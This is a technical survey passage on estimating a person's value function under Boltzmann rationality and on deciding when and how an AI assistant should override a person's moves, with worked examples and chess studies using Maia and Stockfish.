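At $\beta = 0.2$, foresight helps a little, because the person is right to be wary of $s_2$. At $\beta = 1$, it hurts slightly. Going right is the better choice, but foresight reduces its advantage over going left from 0.5 to 0.26, so the person is more likely to go left.

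A person who chooses actions based on their own values can still be inconsistent. With $\beta = 1$, the best action at $s_2$ is worth 1, but the person's choices there are worth 0.76 on average. For any finite $\beta$, the person has some chance of taking each action, so they are inconsistent wherever the actions differ in value.

### Several answers for one person

Without a last turn, the definitions of policy and value may have more than one solution. Take a task with a single state and two actions. Stopping pays nothing and ends the task, while carrying on pays 0.2 and leads back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.98$, carrying on forever is optimal and worth $0.2/0.02 = 10$. For a person with $\beta = 1$ who foresees their own mistakes, three different answers fit the equations:

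| Value of the state | Value of carrying on | Chance of carrying on each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.52 | 63% |
| 2.85 | 2.99 | 95% |
| 9.98 | 9.98 | 99.995% |

The values in each row are correct for the behaviour beside them. Someone who expects to give up soon has little to gain from carrying on and so often gives up, while someone who expects to persist has a lot to gain and persists. Repeated updating settles on the top or bottom row and moves away from the middle one.

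This happens because a Boltzmann average can change by more than any of the values that go into it. If stopping is worth 0 and the value of carrying on rises from 2 to 3, the average rises by about 1.10, from 1.76 to 2.86, because the person also picks the better action more often. The increase is still more than 1 after discounting by 0.98. Littman and Szepesvári show that there is a unique solution if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the operation that combines the action values is a non-expansion, meaning that its result never changes by more than the largest change in any action's value. The maximum and averages with fixed weights are non-expansions, but they note that Boltzmann-weighted averages are not.

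The update can have a single solution even when this condition fails. With two actions per state, the Boltzmann average changes by at most 1.2 times the largest change in an action's value, so the update is a contraction for any $\beta$ if $\gamma$ is below about 0.83. In this case, several solutions can arise only in tasks with longer horizons.

In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) gave what they believe to be the first published decision problem with two distinct solutions. It has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. When they ran SARSA on it with a Boltzmann policy at $\beta = 16.55$, the estimates kept moving between the two solutions and never settled.

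Ending the task after a fixed number of turns restores a single, though perhaps arbitrary, answer. Suppose the single-state task ends after 1,000 turns with no final reward. Working backwards from the end gives a value of 0.33 at the start. If anyone still carrying on at the end gets a bonus of 5, the starting value is 9.98. After discounting, that bonus is worth about a hundred-millionth of a point at the start, so it is irrelevant to an optimal player, but it changes what this person expects to do on every earlier turn.

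*Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2018) limits how far the values can be from $Q^*$. Even if repeated Boltzmann updates never converge, they end up no higher than $Q^*$ and no further below it than a bound that shrinks as $\beta$ grows. For the single-state task with $\beta = 20$, the bound is about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, which describes someone who makes many mistakes, the bound is over 260, which is too loose to be useful because no value in the task exceeds 10. Song and colleagues were training programs to play Atari games, and programs that used the Boltzmann average generally scored higher than those that used the maximum. Being close to $Q^*$ is reassuring for that purpose, but an assistant needs values close to $Q^H$, and must know which of the solutions describes the person it is helping.

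Observing the person can settle this, since someone who stops on a third of turns is not in the bottom row. The problem also disappears if the assistant learns the person's policy from records, as in behavioural cloning. The weights in the average are then fixed, so the expectation equation has one solution for any $\gamma$ below 1.

### Log-sum-exp and the entropy bonus

Many reinforcement learning algorithms avoid multiple solutions by combining action values in a different way:

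$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_a \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta} \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the Boltzmann policy for the same $\beta$, and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is its entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. This log-sum-exp operator is a non-expansion, so with $\gamma$ below 1 the update is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. But the entropy term adds value for randomness that is not part of the task's reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, interprets this added value as the value of being able to choose, compared with having the same lottery over outcomes imposed.

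That may be a reasonable way to design an artificial agent, but it distorts an estimate of what a person will achieve. At $s_2$ with $\beta = 1$, the log-sum-exp value is 1.13, more than the best possible reward of 1. The person's average reward there is 0.76. If going right were the only action at $s_2$, both formulas would give 1. Adding the option to go left lowers the expected reward, because the person sometimes takes it, but raises the log-sum-exp value.

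The bonus can also reverse a ranking. It is at most $\ln(n)/\beta$ for $n$ actions, so it is largest for people who make the most mistakes. At $s_2$ the log-sum-exp value is above 1 for every finite $\beta$, while going left at $s_0$ ends the task and earns no bonus. An assistant that used these values would always send the person right, even someone with $\beta = 0.2$, for whom going right is worth only 0.20.

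Asadi and Littman propose an operator called mellowmax, which takes the logarithm of the mean of the exponentials instead of their sum. It is also a non-expansion, and it never exceeds the maximum. With its parameter set to 1, its value at $s_2$ is 0.43. This is the true expected reward of a Boltzmann-rational person, but only if their $\beta$ is about 0.46. In general, the matching $\beta$ varies from state to state. Asadi and Littman chose mellowmax to make learning stable, so it would be a coincidence if people's error rates varied in the same way as this $\beta$.

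A modeller can also keep log-sum-exp for predicting choices and drop the bonus when valuing them. The modeller first solves the log-sum-exp equation and takes the resulting Boltzmann policy, then evaluates that policy with the ordinary expectation equation on the true reward. Both equations have unique solutions, and the result is a genuine $V^H$ for the modelled person. But the bonus still affects the predicted behaviour. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that this person goes right at $s_0$ approaches 2/3, because two of the three ways through the task start with going right. In the single-state task with $\beta = 1$, the person carries on 99.995% of the time in the only solution, so the model cannot describe the person who keeps giving up.

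## When to override a person, and with which action

An assistant that knows $V^H$ can calculate the gain from a single override in any state. Deciding in which states to override is harder, because each override takes some of the person's attention and control. The best action also depends on how much the assistant will help later, so the assistant has to choose the timing and the action together.

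### The override problem

Narayanan and colleagues describe the assistant with two functions. The gating function $\phi(s)$ is the probability that the assistant overrides in state $s$, and the override policy $\pi^I(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action when it does. Mixing these with the person's policy gives the combined policy:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \phi(s)\,\pi^I(a \mid s) + \left(1-\phi(s)\right)\pi^H(a \mid s)$$

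The assistant chooses $\phi$ and $\pi^I$ to maximise $J(\bar\pi)$, the expected return of the combined policy averaged over starting states. The override budget $B$ limits the share of the $T$ turns on which it may override:

$$\max_{\phi,\,\pi^I} J(\bar\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(s_t)\right] \le B$$

The limit applies on average. With $B = 0.1$ and games of 40 moves, the assistant may average four overrides per game, with ten in one game and none in another. A fixed cap on overrides in each game is a different constraint and can lead to a different answer.

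### A single override

If the assistant may override only once, the person makes every later choice. However badly the person plays, taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then worth exactly $Q^H(s,a)$, and doing nothing is worth exactly $V^H(s)$. The best action has the highest $Q^H(s,a)$, and it improves the expected return by the override gain $\Delta^H(s,a)$.

The best moment to override is harder to identify. Narayanan and colleagues propose that, given a complete record of the person's path, the assistant should have overridden in the state where doing so would have gained the most. This criterion can pick the wrong state. Suppose a chess player has one good move, which leads to an expected score of 0.6, and plays it 80% of the time. Otherwise the player blunders into a position with an expected score of 0.1, which an override would raise to 0.4. No override helps after the good move. The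 player's expected score in the first position is 0.5, so an override there gains 0.1, while an override after the blunder gains 0.3. If the player blunders, the criterion selects the second position, for an expected score of 0.4, although overriding in the first position would have given 0.6.

The criterion fails because $\Delta^H$ compares the override with the person's average choice, even though the record shows which choice the person made. With full hindsight, the assistant should instead add the rewards collected before each state to the highest $Q^H$ available there, and compare these totals across states.

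A live assistant has no such record and must decide as each state comes up. For any rule that uses only the past and present, the expected improvement is the average (discounted) $\Delta^H$ at the moment of the override, so the gains are the right thing to compare. Let $O(s)$ be the expected benefit of still having the override in state $s$:

$$O(s) = \max\left\{\max_a \Delta^H(s,a),\ \ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^H}\left[O(s')\right]\right\}$$

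The first term is the gain from overriding now. The second is the expected benefit of letting the person move and keeping the override for later. In the chess example, overriding now gains 0.1. Waiting gains 0.3 in 20% of games, or 0.06 on average, so the assistant should override now.

This is an optimal stopping problem, in which someone sees offers one at a time and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. The gain needed to justify overriding usually falls as the end approaches. Suppose ten moves remain and the best gain available on each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1, whatever happened before. On the first move, the assistant should override only for a gain above 0.085. On the ninth, it should override for any gain above 0.05, and on the last, for any gain. This rule gains 0.086 on average, compared with 0.05 for overriding immediately. Narayanan and colleagues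 identify the stopping problem but do not test a solution to it.

### Deciding before or after the person's move

So far the assistant has had to decide before it knows what the person will do. If it sees that the person is about to take action $b$, the gain from substituting $a$ is $Q^H(s,a) - Q^H(s,b)$. Averaged over the person's possible moves, this equals $\Delta^H(s,a)$, so always overriding in state $s$ gains the same amount on average whether or not the assistant sees the move first. Seeing the move helps because the assistant can save the override when the person is about to choose well. In the chess example, it would override only the 20% of moves that are blunders, gaining 0.5 each time, and would still have the override in the other 80% of games.

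*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) tested whether it helps a teacher to see a student's move before advising, with programs as both teachers and students. A trained teacher could advise a limited number of times while a student learned to play Pac-Man. In one version, the student announced each move in advance, so the teacher could save its advice for mistakes. Students consistently learned faster this way than when the teacher advised without knowing the move. The teacher could also predict the student's moves from earlier play. In two of the experiments, predictions that were right about 80% of the time worked as well as announcements. In another, where accuracy was 61%, predicting was slightly worse than advising without any prediction.

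An intended action can also carry information that the assistant lacks. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an artificial example in which a doctor decides whether to give a patient a drug. The assistant knows the patient's steroid level, but only the doctor knows the patient's mood and wealth, which also affect the result. Given only the steroid level, giving the drug and withholding it look equally good, with a 55% chance of good health at a low level and 45% at a high one. The doctor always picks the worse option for the patient and succeeds only 25% of the time at a low level and 15% at a high one. An assistant that sees the doctor's decision and does the opposite succeeds 85% and 75% of the time.

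Zhang and Bareinboim prove that seeing the person's intended action never lowers the best return that an assistant with the final say can reach. It doesn't raise that return if the person's choice depends only on what the assistant already sees. In chess, the assistant sees the same board as the player, so it can use the player's intended move to tell whether an override is necessary, but not to find the best move. They also simulate an assistant that can consult a doctor only a limited number of times. Consulting on up to half of the turns gave about 46% of the benefit of always consulting.

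### Several overrides

$Q^H(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then leaving every later choice to the person. If the assistant may step in again, $Q^H$ underestimates the value of actions that lead to states where a second override would help. The correct values are those of the combined policy, but that policy depends on the overrides the assistant is trying to choose.

With a fixed number of overrides, the assistant can resolve this circularity by counting how many it has left. Let $W_k(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ with $k$ overrides remaining. With none left, $W_0(s) = V^H(s)$. Otherwise,

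$$W_k(s) = \max \begin{cases} \displaystyle\max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{k-1}(s')\Big] \\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_a \pi^H(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_k(s')\Big] \end{cases}$$

The upper line is the value of overriding with the best action and continuing with one fewer override, and the lower line is the value of letting the person choose and keeping all $k$. For $k=1$ the upper line is the highest $Q^H(s,a)$, so the recursion includes the stopping problem as a special case. As the number of overrides grows, $W_k$ goes from the person's value to the optimal value $V^*$. It equals $V^*$ once $k$ is at least the number of turns left, because the assistant can then control every turn.

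In the two-turn example, where the person goes left at $s_0$ and would toss a coin at $s_2$, the recursion gives these values:

| State | $W_0$ | $W_1$ | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

From $s_0$, one override is worth nothing. Using it immediately to send the person right lowers the expected return to 0, and if the assistant saves it for $s_2$, the person never gets there. Two overrides are worth 0.5, because the assistant can send the person right twice.

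An assistant that overrides only when $\Delta^H$ is positive never makes its first override, because no action at $s_0$ has a positive gain, however many overrides remain. The second override provides all the benefit, contrary to the usual intuition that the first unit of help does the most good.

In the same example, the assistant cannot improve on a return of 0.5 if it can override at most once per run. If the limit is instead an average of one override per run, it can override twice in half of the runs and not at all in the rest, for an average return of 0.75.

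Narayanan and colleagues replace the values of the combined policy with $Q^H$. They justify this when few overrides are allowed, because rare overrides barely change the person's path. They also take the frequency of each state from the person's unaided play. The problem then reduces to using a limited number of overrides where the gains are largest, and the solution is to override whenever the best $\Delta^H$ exceeds a threshold. They call this a heuristic, and it can fail, as in the two-turn example, where the assistant has to accept a loss at $s_0$ to reach a larger gain at $s_2$, a state the person never visits alone.

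### A price for each override

An assistant can also treat overrides as unlimited but subtract a price $c$ from the return for each one. It then needs only one value function, because it no longer has to count the overrides left:

$$U(s) = \max\left\{\max_a \Big[R(s,a) - c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right]\Big],\ \ \sum_a \pi^H(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right]\Big]\right\}$$

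In the two-turn example, overriding twice returns $1 - 2c$, where $c$ is the penalty for each override. This beats the unaided return of 0.5 when $c < 0.25$. With $c = 0.1$, for instance, $U(s_2) = 0.9$ and $U(s_0) = 0.8$. If the assistant sees the person's move before deciding, it has to override at $s_2$ only when the coin flip gives the wrong move. The expected return is then $1 - 1.5c$, which beats 0.5 when $c < 1/3$.

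A penalty for each override can replace a limit on the average number of overrides, since raising the penalty makes overrides rarer. At a penalty of exactly 0.25, overriding twice and never overriding do equally well, and mixing the two can give any average between zero and two overrides per run.

*Timing is Everything* (2022) trains an artificial agent with a similar penalty. One network chooses an action, a second decides whether to take it, and each action taken subtracts its penalty from the reward. Both networks learn from the returns of their joint behaviour, so the second can in principle learn that acting now is worth the penalty only if another action will follow.

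### What the simple rule still guarantees

Overriding only where $\Delta^H$ is positive can miss large gains, but if the values are exact, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that it never does worse than the unaided person. The guarantee holds for any number of overrides, even when there are so many that $Q^H$ badly underestimates what the person and assistant can achieve together.

A single override chosen by optimal play has no such guarantee, as the two-turn example shows. Optimal play is safe to follow again if the assistant controls every remaining turn, because the person then can't make later mistakes.

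In practice the assistant can only estimate the gains. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gain, the assistant can keep the guarantee by overriding only where the estimated gain exceeds $\varepsilon$. With a lower threshold, some overrides may do harm. The guarantee also assumes that the person's policy stays the same after an override, which may be false if the person becomes annoyed or stops paying attention.

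### Paying a person to choose differently

An assistant that cannot replace a person's action may be able to make a better one more attractive. Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, study "action nudges", extra rewards offered at the moment of choice. The person picks the action with the highest perceived value, which may be distorted by short-sightedness or by too strong a preference for immediate rewards. The smallest effective nudge equals the difference in perceived value between the action the person would take and the action the assistant wants. In the two-turn example, a completely short-sighted person at $s_0$ would value going left at 0.5 and going right at 0. A nudge of 0.5 would be enough to send this person right, and none would be needed at $s_2$, where the better action also has the higher immediate reward.

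The budget limits the expected total payment. Because Yu and Ho calculate every price in advance, they can find the best nudges exactly with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each time, with the nudges in place. The solution therefore accounts for later nudges, unlike the threshold on $\Delta^H$. They also prove that when a person is short-sighted, help designed for an unbiased person can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward that help designed with the correct model would achieve.

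Yu and Ho tested nudges on 300 online workers, who moved through a 10-by-10 grid and could see rewards only one to three squares away. Nudges raised the average reward by 119.2 points, at a cost of 50.3. Changing the grid's rewards in advance raised it by 142.9 points, at a cost of 73.7, so the net benefit was almost the same. The nudges worked even though people often departed from the short-sighted model used to set their costs, which predicted 54% of moves without help and 69% with nudges.

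### Advice budgets and the teacher's own values

Torrey and Taylor's teachers decide when to advise by the importance of a state, which is the gap between the best and worst actions according to the teacher's own values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The teacher advises when $I(s)$ exceeds a threshold, and always recommends its own action. This rule requires no model of the student, but it ignores how likely each mistake is. A chess position in which one absurd move loses the game has high importance even if no player would make that move. In the two-turn example, a teacher with optimal values gives $s_0$ an importance of 0.5 and $s_2$ an importance of 2. With a single piece of advice and a threshold of 1, it would never advise, because the person would not reach $s_2$ without advice at $s_0$. With a threshold below 0.5, it would use its advice at $s_0$ to send the person right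 and have none left for $s_2$.

The students in these experiments were learning, however, so advice could improve their later choices as well as the current one. In Pac-Man, the teacher could advise 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. When teacher and student used the same features to describe the game, saving advice for important states was slightly but consistently better than using it all at the start. Some students outperformed their teachers. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also used Pac-Man and found that both a teacher's average score and how much the score varies relative to that average matter when judging its advice.

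### Learning when to switch control

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, use an algorithm to choose whether the person or the machine acts on each turn. The machine's policy is fixed, so the algorithm decides only whether to use it. The total cost has three parts: the cost of what happens in the task, a cost for each turn the person acts, and a cost for each change of control. The last part discourages rapid handovers. A cost per override would not, because it would be the same for two separate overrides as for two consecutive ones, even though the separate ones require more changes of control.

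The algorithm works backwards from the last turn and values each choice assuming the best switching afterwards. It can therefore accept a short-term loss for a later gain, as the two-turn example requires. It starts without a model of the person's policy, the machine's policy or how the environment responds, and chooses using the most favourable estimates that fit the data so far. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that its total shortfall from the best switching policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero.

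Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested their algorithm only in simulation, on a three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had trained on roads without traffic, and the simulated drivers steered by noisy estimates of the danger just ahead. The algorithm learned to give control to the machine in light traffic and to the driver in heavy traffic. The method assumes that taking or losing control does not change how people drive. The researchers acknowledge that it often does, so real drivers may be harder to assist.

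### Narrowing the person's choices

An assistant can also remove the worst options and let the person choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, rescale a trained AI agent's action values to run from 0 to 1 and let the person take any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest. Every action is available at $\varepsilon = 1$, and essentially only the agent's first choice is available at $\varepsilon = 0$. Adding a little random noise to the cut-off makes the average result change smoothly with $\varepsilon$, so a search algorithm can rule out ranges of $\varepsilon$ without testing every value in them.

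The values come from the agent and do not describe the person. But Straitouri and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ by the total reward that people earn when the restriction applies on every turn, so the choice reflects the combined policy. Continuing the restriction matters in the two-turn example, where removing left at both turns gives a return of 1 but removing it only at $s_0$ gives 0.

In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire on a 10-by-10 grid. On each turn, the system greyed out some of the burning squares, and the player chose one of the others to extinguish. At the best setting, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people with a free choice and 2.31% higher than that of the AI agent alone. The agent was much better than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from ruling out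 moves it rated poorly. The small lead over the agent suggests that people still added something when choosing among the remaining moves. Straitouri and colleagues selected the best setting on the same games they used to measure its benefit, so the 2.31% may be a slight overestimate.

If $\varepsilon$ is chosen correctly, the average result cannot be worse than either the person's or the agent's alone, because the extreme values of $\varepsilon$ reproduce those cases. But finding the right value requires many games with real people, and this study cost £5,280. The system used the same $\varepsilon$ in every state. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that varying it by state could improve the results, since the system could then restrict people more in states where they tend to go wrong than in states where they choose well.

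## Estimating a person's value function and testing it in chess

Every rule in the previous section requires $V^H$ or $Q^H$, which an assistant can estimate only from records of people's actions and their outcomes. Chess is suitable for this estimation because the Lichess database holds over 7.5 billion games between people, along with the players' ratings.

### Predicting results and playing games forward

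One method trains a model to predict the final return directly. In chess, each training example pairs a position and the players' ratings with the result of the game, and the model's output for a new position is an estimate of $V^H$. The other method averages the results of many rollouts, which are simulated games that a behavioural clone of the person plays out from the position. Either method can estimate $Q^H(s,a)$ by valuing the position that follows the move $a$.

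Direct prediction uses real people's results, so it doesn't depend on a clone being accurate, and it needs only one calculation per position. But it averages over the people who reached similar positions. A beginner who gives up a knight for an attack has often seen the idea before, so beginners' results after that sacrifice overstate what another beginner would achieve if an assistant made the move for them. A clone trained on the same games has the same bias, because it learns the follow-up from players who knew it.

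Rollouts also add noise. With 64 rollouts, the standard error of the average score is up to about 6 percentage points. If the clone's predictions of how people play are slightly off, the error recurs on every later move.

### How errors in the policy become errors in value

The performance difference lemma limits the damage that a wrong clone can do. Let $\hat\pi$ be the clone's policy. In any state, the total variation distance between the clone and the person is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, or the share of probability that the clone puts on the wrong actions. Applied to the two policies, the lemma gives

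$$V^H(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^H}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_a \left(\pi^H(a \mid s_t) - \hat\pi(a \mid s_t)\right) Q^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a)\right].$$

If each reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no return exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The inner sum is then at most the distance in that state times $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The discounts $\gamma^t$ add up to another $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if $\varepsilon$ is the (discounted) average distance over the states the person visits,

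$$\left|V^H(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ counts the chances to deviate, and the other limits the return that a single deviation can lose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, an average policy error of 1% allows a value error of 100, which is the largest return possible. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove the same bound with an extra factor of 2, because they allow rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$. The square is unavoidable in general, because *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), by the same three researchers, gives a three-state task in which the loss grows this fast.

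This bound is infinite for chess, where $\gamma = 1$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a version for tasks that end, in which the value error is at most on the order of the product of the range of total reward, the number of moves and the error per move. This version holds for imitating any policy, including a bad one. Over 40 moves, an error of 1% per move could shift the expected score by 0.4.

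That would require nearly every deviation to turn a win into a loss. The moves that a clone confuses are often about equally good, and some of its errors make the person's play look better than it is while others make it look worse. Foster and colleagues also prove that a suitably trained clone does not necessarily need more recorded games when the games are longer. This holds if the total reward has a fixed range, as in chess, and if some setting of the model reproduces the person's policy exactly, which is doubtful for real people.

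### Rare positions and lucky estimates

The bound averages over states that the person visits, but an override can lead to states the person doesn't visit. In the two-turn example, the records contain only left moves at $s_0$, so a clone that always goes left there has $\varepsilon = 0$ and correctly values $s_0$ at 0.5. But if the clone always goes right at $s_2$, the assistant will estimate $Q^H(s_0,\text{right})$ at 1 instead of 0, and its override will lower the expected return by 0.5. So the estimates are least reliable for the overrides that change the person's path most. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* notes that this problem arises with a second override, because the first tends to leave a weak player in an unusually strong position. The value estimates still worked well enough in its engine games.

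Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates adds a further error. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, all truly worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will average about 0.60, so the assistant will expect to gain 0.10 from an override that gains nothing. Rarely played moves have noisier estimates, so they will have the highest estimate more often than they should.

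*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports a possible case of moves being overestimated by chance. Opening replies that had scored best in a survey of games between weakened versions of Stockfish did no better in new games than letting Stockfish choose freely. The survey had not included free choice, so luck is not the only possible explanation. Scoring the chosen move again with fresh data removes the part of the overestimate that comes from chance, but not an error that the model makes every time.

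### Maia and later models of human play

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced nine chess engines called Maia, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value estimate, which is the probability that the player to move will win. Maia doesn't search ahead, because adding search made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

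The natural alternative, a strong engine made weaker, was a poor model of people. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how far ahead Stockfish could look, it matched 33–41% of human moves. Its strongest versions were generally the best predictors, even of weak players' moves. Each Maia engine was most accurate for players rated close to its training rating, with a peak accuracy of 51–53%. All the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, which matters here because bad moves separate $V^H$ from $V^*$.

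Later models cover all ratings with a single network. Maia-2, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes, takes the rating categories of both players as inputs, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Allie, from Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, also models thinking time and resignations. When it played people rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength was on average within 49 rating points of theirs. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared all four on 884,049 positions from fast games:

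| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Allie and Maia-3 also see the moves that led to the position, which can reveal a player's plans.

An accuracy of 57% does not mean that $\varepsilon$ is 43%. If players of some rating choose among three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a perfect model of them has $\varepsilon = 0$ but predicts only half of their moves. A model that always picked the most likely move would be just as accurate but would have $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and its rollouts would all follow one line. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes a similar criticism of accuracy. For an assistant, the more useful test would be whether the model's predicted scores match real results after moves that people rarely play.

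A rating also describes a person only coarsely. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes how to continue training a Maia engine on one player's games. This adds 4 to 5 points of accuracy but needs at least 5,000 games, according to *Matilda* (2026), and with about 1,000 games the general model is often better. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from the players in a reference group who most resemble the player being modeled, so it needs only about 20 games.

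### A single override in simulation

Narayanan and colleagues made their own clone from a pretrained network of Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing itself. They trained the network further on 256 million positions from Lichess games of 3 to 8 minutes per player. The positions came evenly from players rated between 400 and 2800. The network takes the players' ratings as an input and predicts both the next move and the result of the game. Like Maia-2, it isn't given the earlier moves.

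To test a single override, they drew 100,000 random positions from games at each of five ratings (800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400). In each position, they compared the move the person played, Stockfish's choice, and the move with the highest predicted result for a player of that rating, which they call Valuemax. After each of these moves, the clone played both sides to the end of the game 64 times.

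Valuemax did best at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was above 2 percentage points at 800 but only about 0.3 at 2400. With half a million positions, chance is not a plausible explanation for the lead. But the same network supplied the value estimates used to choose moves and the policy used to play out the games. If it wrongly predicts that beginners handle some kind of attack well, Valuemax will steer towards such attacks and the simulated beginners will win them. Scoring the moves with rollouts guards against lucky value estimates, because the rollouts are new data, but it cannot reveal a mistake about people that the value estimates and the policy both learned from the same games.

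A lead of 2 points is one extra win in 50 games. Changing a single move probably made little difference in most of those random positions, so the average hides a few positions where the choice mattered a great deal.

### Repeated overrides in simulation

In a second simulation, the clone played whole games from the starting position, and the assistant overrode its moves according to the threshold rule from the previous section. Narayanan and colleagues played 2,560 games for each combination of rating, threshold and method.

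For players rated 800, Valuemax beat Stockfish even when the assistant chose up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it was ahead only when the assistant chose up to about 5% of the moves, or two in a 40-move game. Stockfish did better at every rating once overrides were frequent enough. This fits the theory in the previous section, because $Q^H$ doesn't account for later overrides. Narayanan and colleagues add that frequent overrides lead to positions where the value estimates are less reliable, but the simulation doesn't separate the two causes.

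The crossover points are approximate because each win rate, with 2,560 games, has a standard error of up to 1 percentage point. At 2400, the single-override lead was only a third of a point. The much wider range at 800 is harder to attribute to noise.

When the assistant chose about 5% of moves, the positions that triggered overrides differed with the player's rating. For players rated 800, positions in which the opponent's king was especially exposed were 19 percentage points more common among overrides than among other moves. For players rated 2400, king safety was not among the ten features that differed most, possibly because only weak players need help to finish an attack.

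### The study with human players

Both simulations used artificial players, so Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 people from local chess clubs. Each person played 30 games, ten for each of the three methods. In each game, they took over from the middle of a recorded game, just after the method had made a move. They had three minutes plus two seconds per move and played against the clone, set to the rating of the position.

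On ordinary positions, a lead of one or two points could take tens of thousands of games to detect. The researchers therefore chose 100 positions, 20 at each of the five ratings, where they predicted that Valuemax would score at least 20 points more than both Stockfish's move and the clone's usual play.

| Players' rating | Players | Games per method | Valuemax compared with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
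| 800–1600 | 7 | 70 | More than 35 points better |
| 1600–2000 | 6 | 60 | Significantly better |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | 70 | No difference |

Below 2000, Valuemax also beat the human move, and both comparisons were significant ($p < 0.001$). This is the best evidence so far that help based on $V^H$ works for real people. With 70 games per method, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 8 points, so a 35-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. The exact size of the lead is uncertain because the data come from seven people.

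The same arithmetic applies to the strongest group. Seventy games were probably enough to detect the predicted lead of 20 points, but a lead of 5 or 10 could easily have gone undetected. The lead was likely to be somewhat smaller than predicted, because some positions selected for their extreme predictions had them only by chance. This cannot explain the result for the weakest group, where the real lead was much larger than predicted. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that their simulations overestimate how good Stockfish's moves are for weak players and underestimate how good they are for strong ones. They also point out that strong players are harder to model.

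Three features of the design limit what we can conclude about an assistant in use. The most obvious is the choice of positions. The lead could be 35 points in positions where the model expects a large one and still average 2 points over a whole game, and the study doesn't report how often such positions come up.

A move can score well because the person handles the resulting position well or because the opponent handles it badly. The opponent in the study was the same clone that had helped to choose the moves, so the study tested only how people handle the positions, not how human opponents do. A trap that fools the clone but not a human opponent would have counted in Valuemax's favour.

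Players also could not refuse the move. They saw the board only after it was made, in a game that someone else had begun. A player partway through their own plan might reject the same move, or accept it but keep following the original plan.

The version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* acknowledges that the positions were selected, the players were few and the moves were imposed. It says only that Valuemax chooses better moves once the assistant has decided to override, whereas the earlier preprint presented the first simulation as confirming that Valuemax is the optimal strategy for a single override.

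### How much timing adds

Narayanan and colleagues left the timing of a single override untested, but *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* tests it with engines instead of people. Its subject is cheating, so the "assistant" is a full-strength Stockfish that secretly helps White. White and Black are both versions of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500. The averages come from a million games each:

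| When the helper used its one move | White's average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.515 |
| At a random point | 0.512 |
| As soon as the gain passed a tuned threshold | 0.656 |
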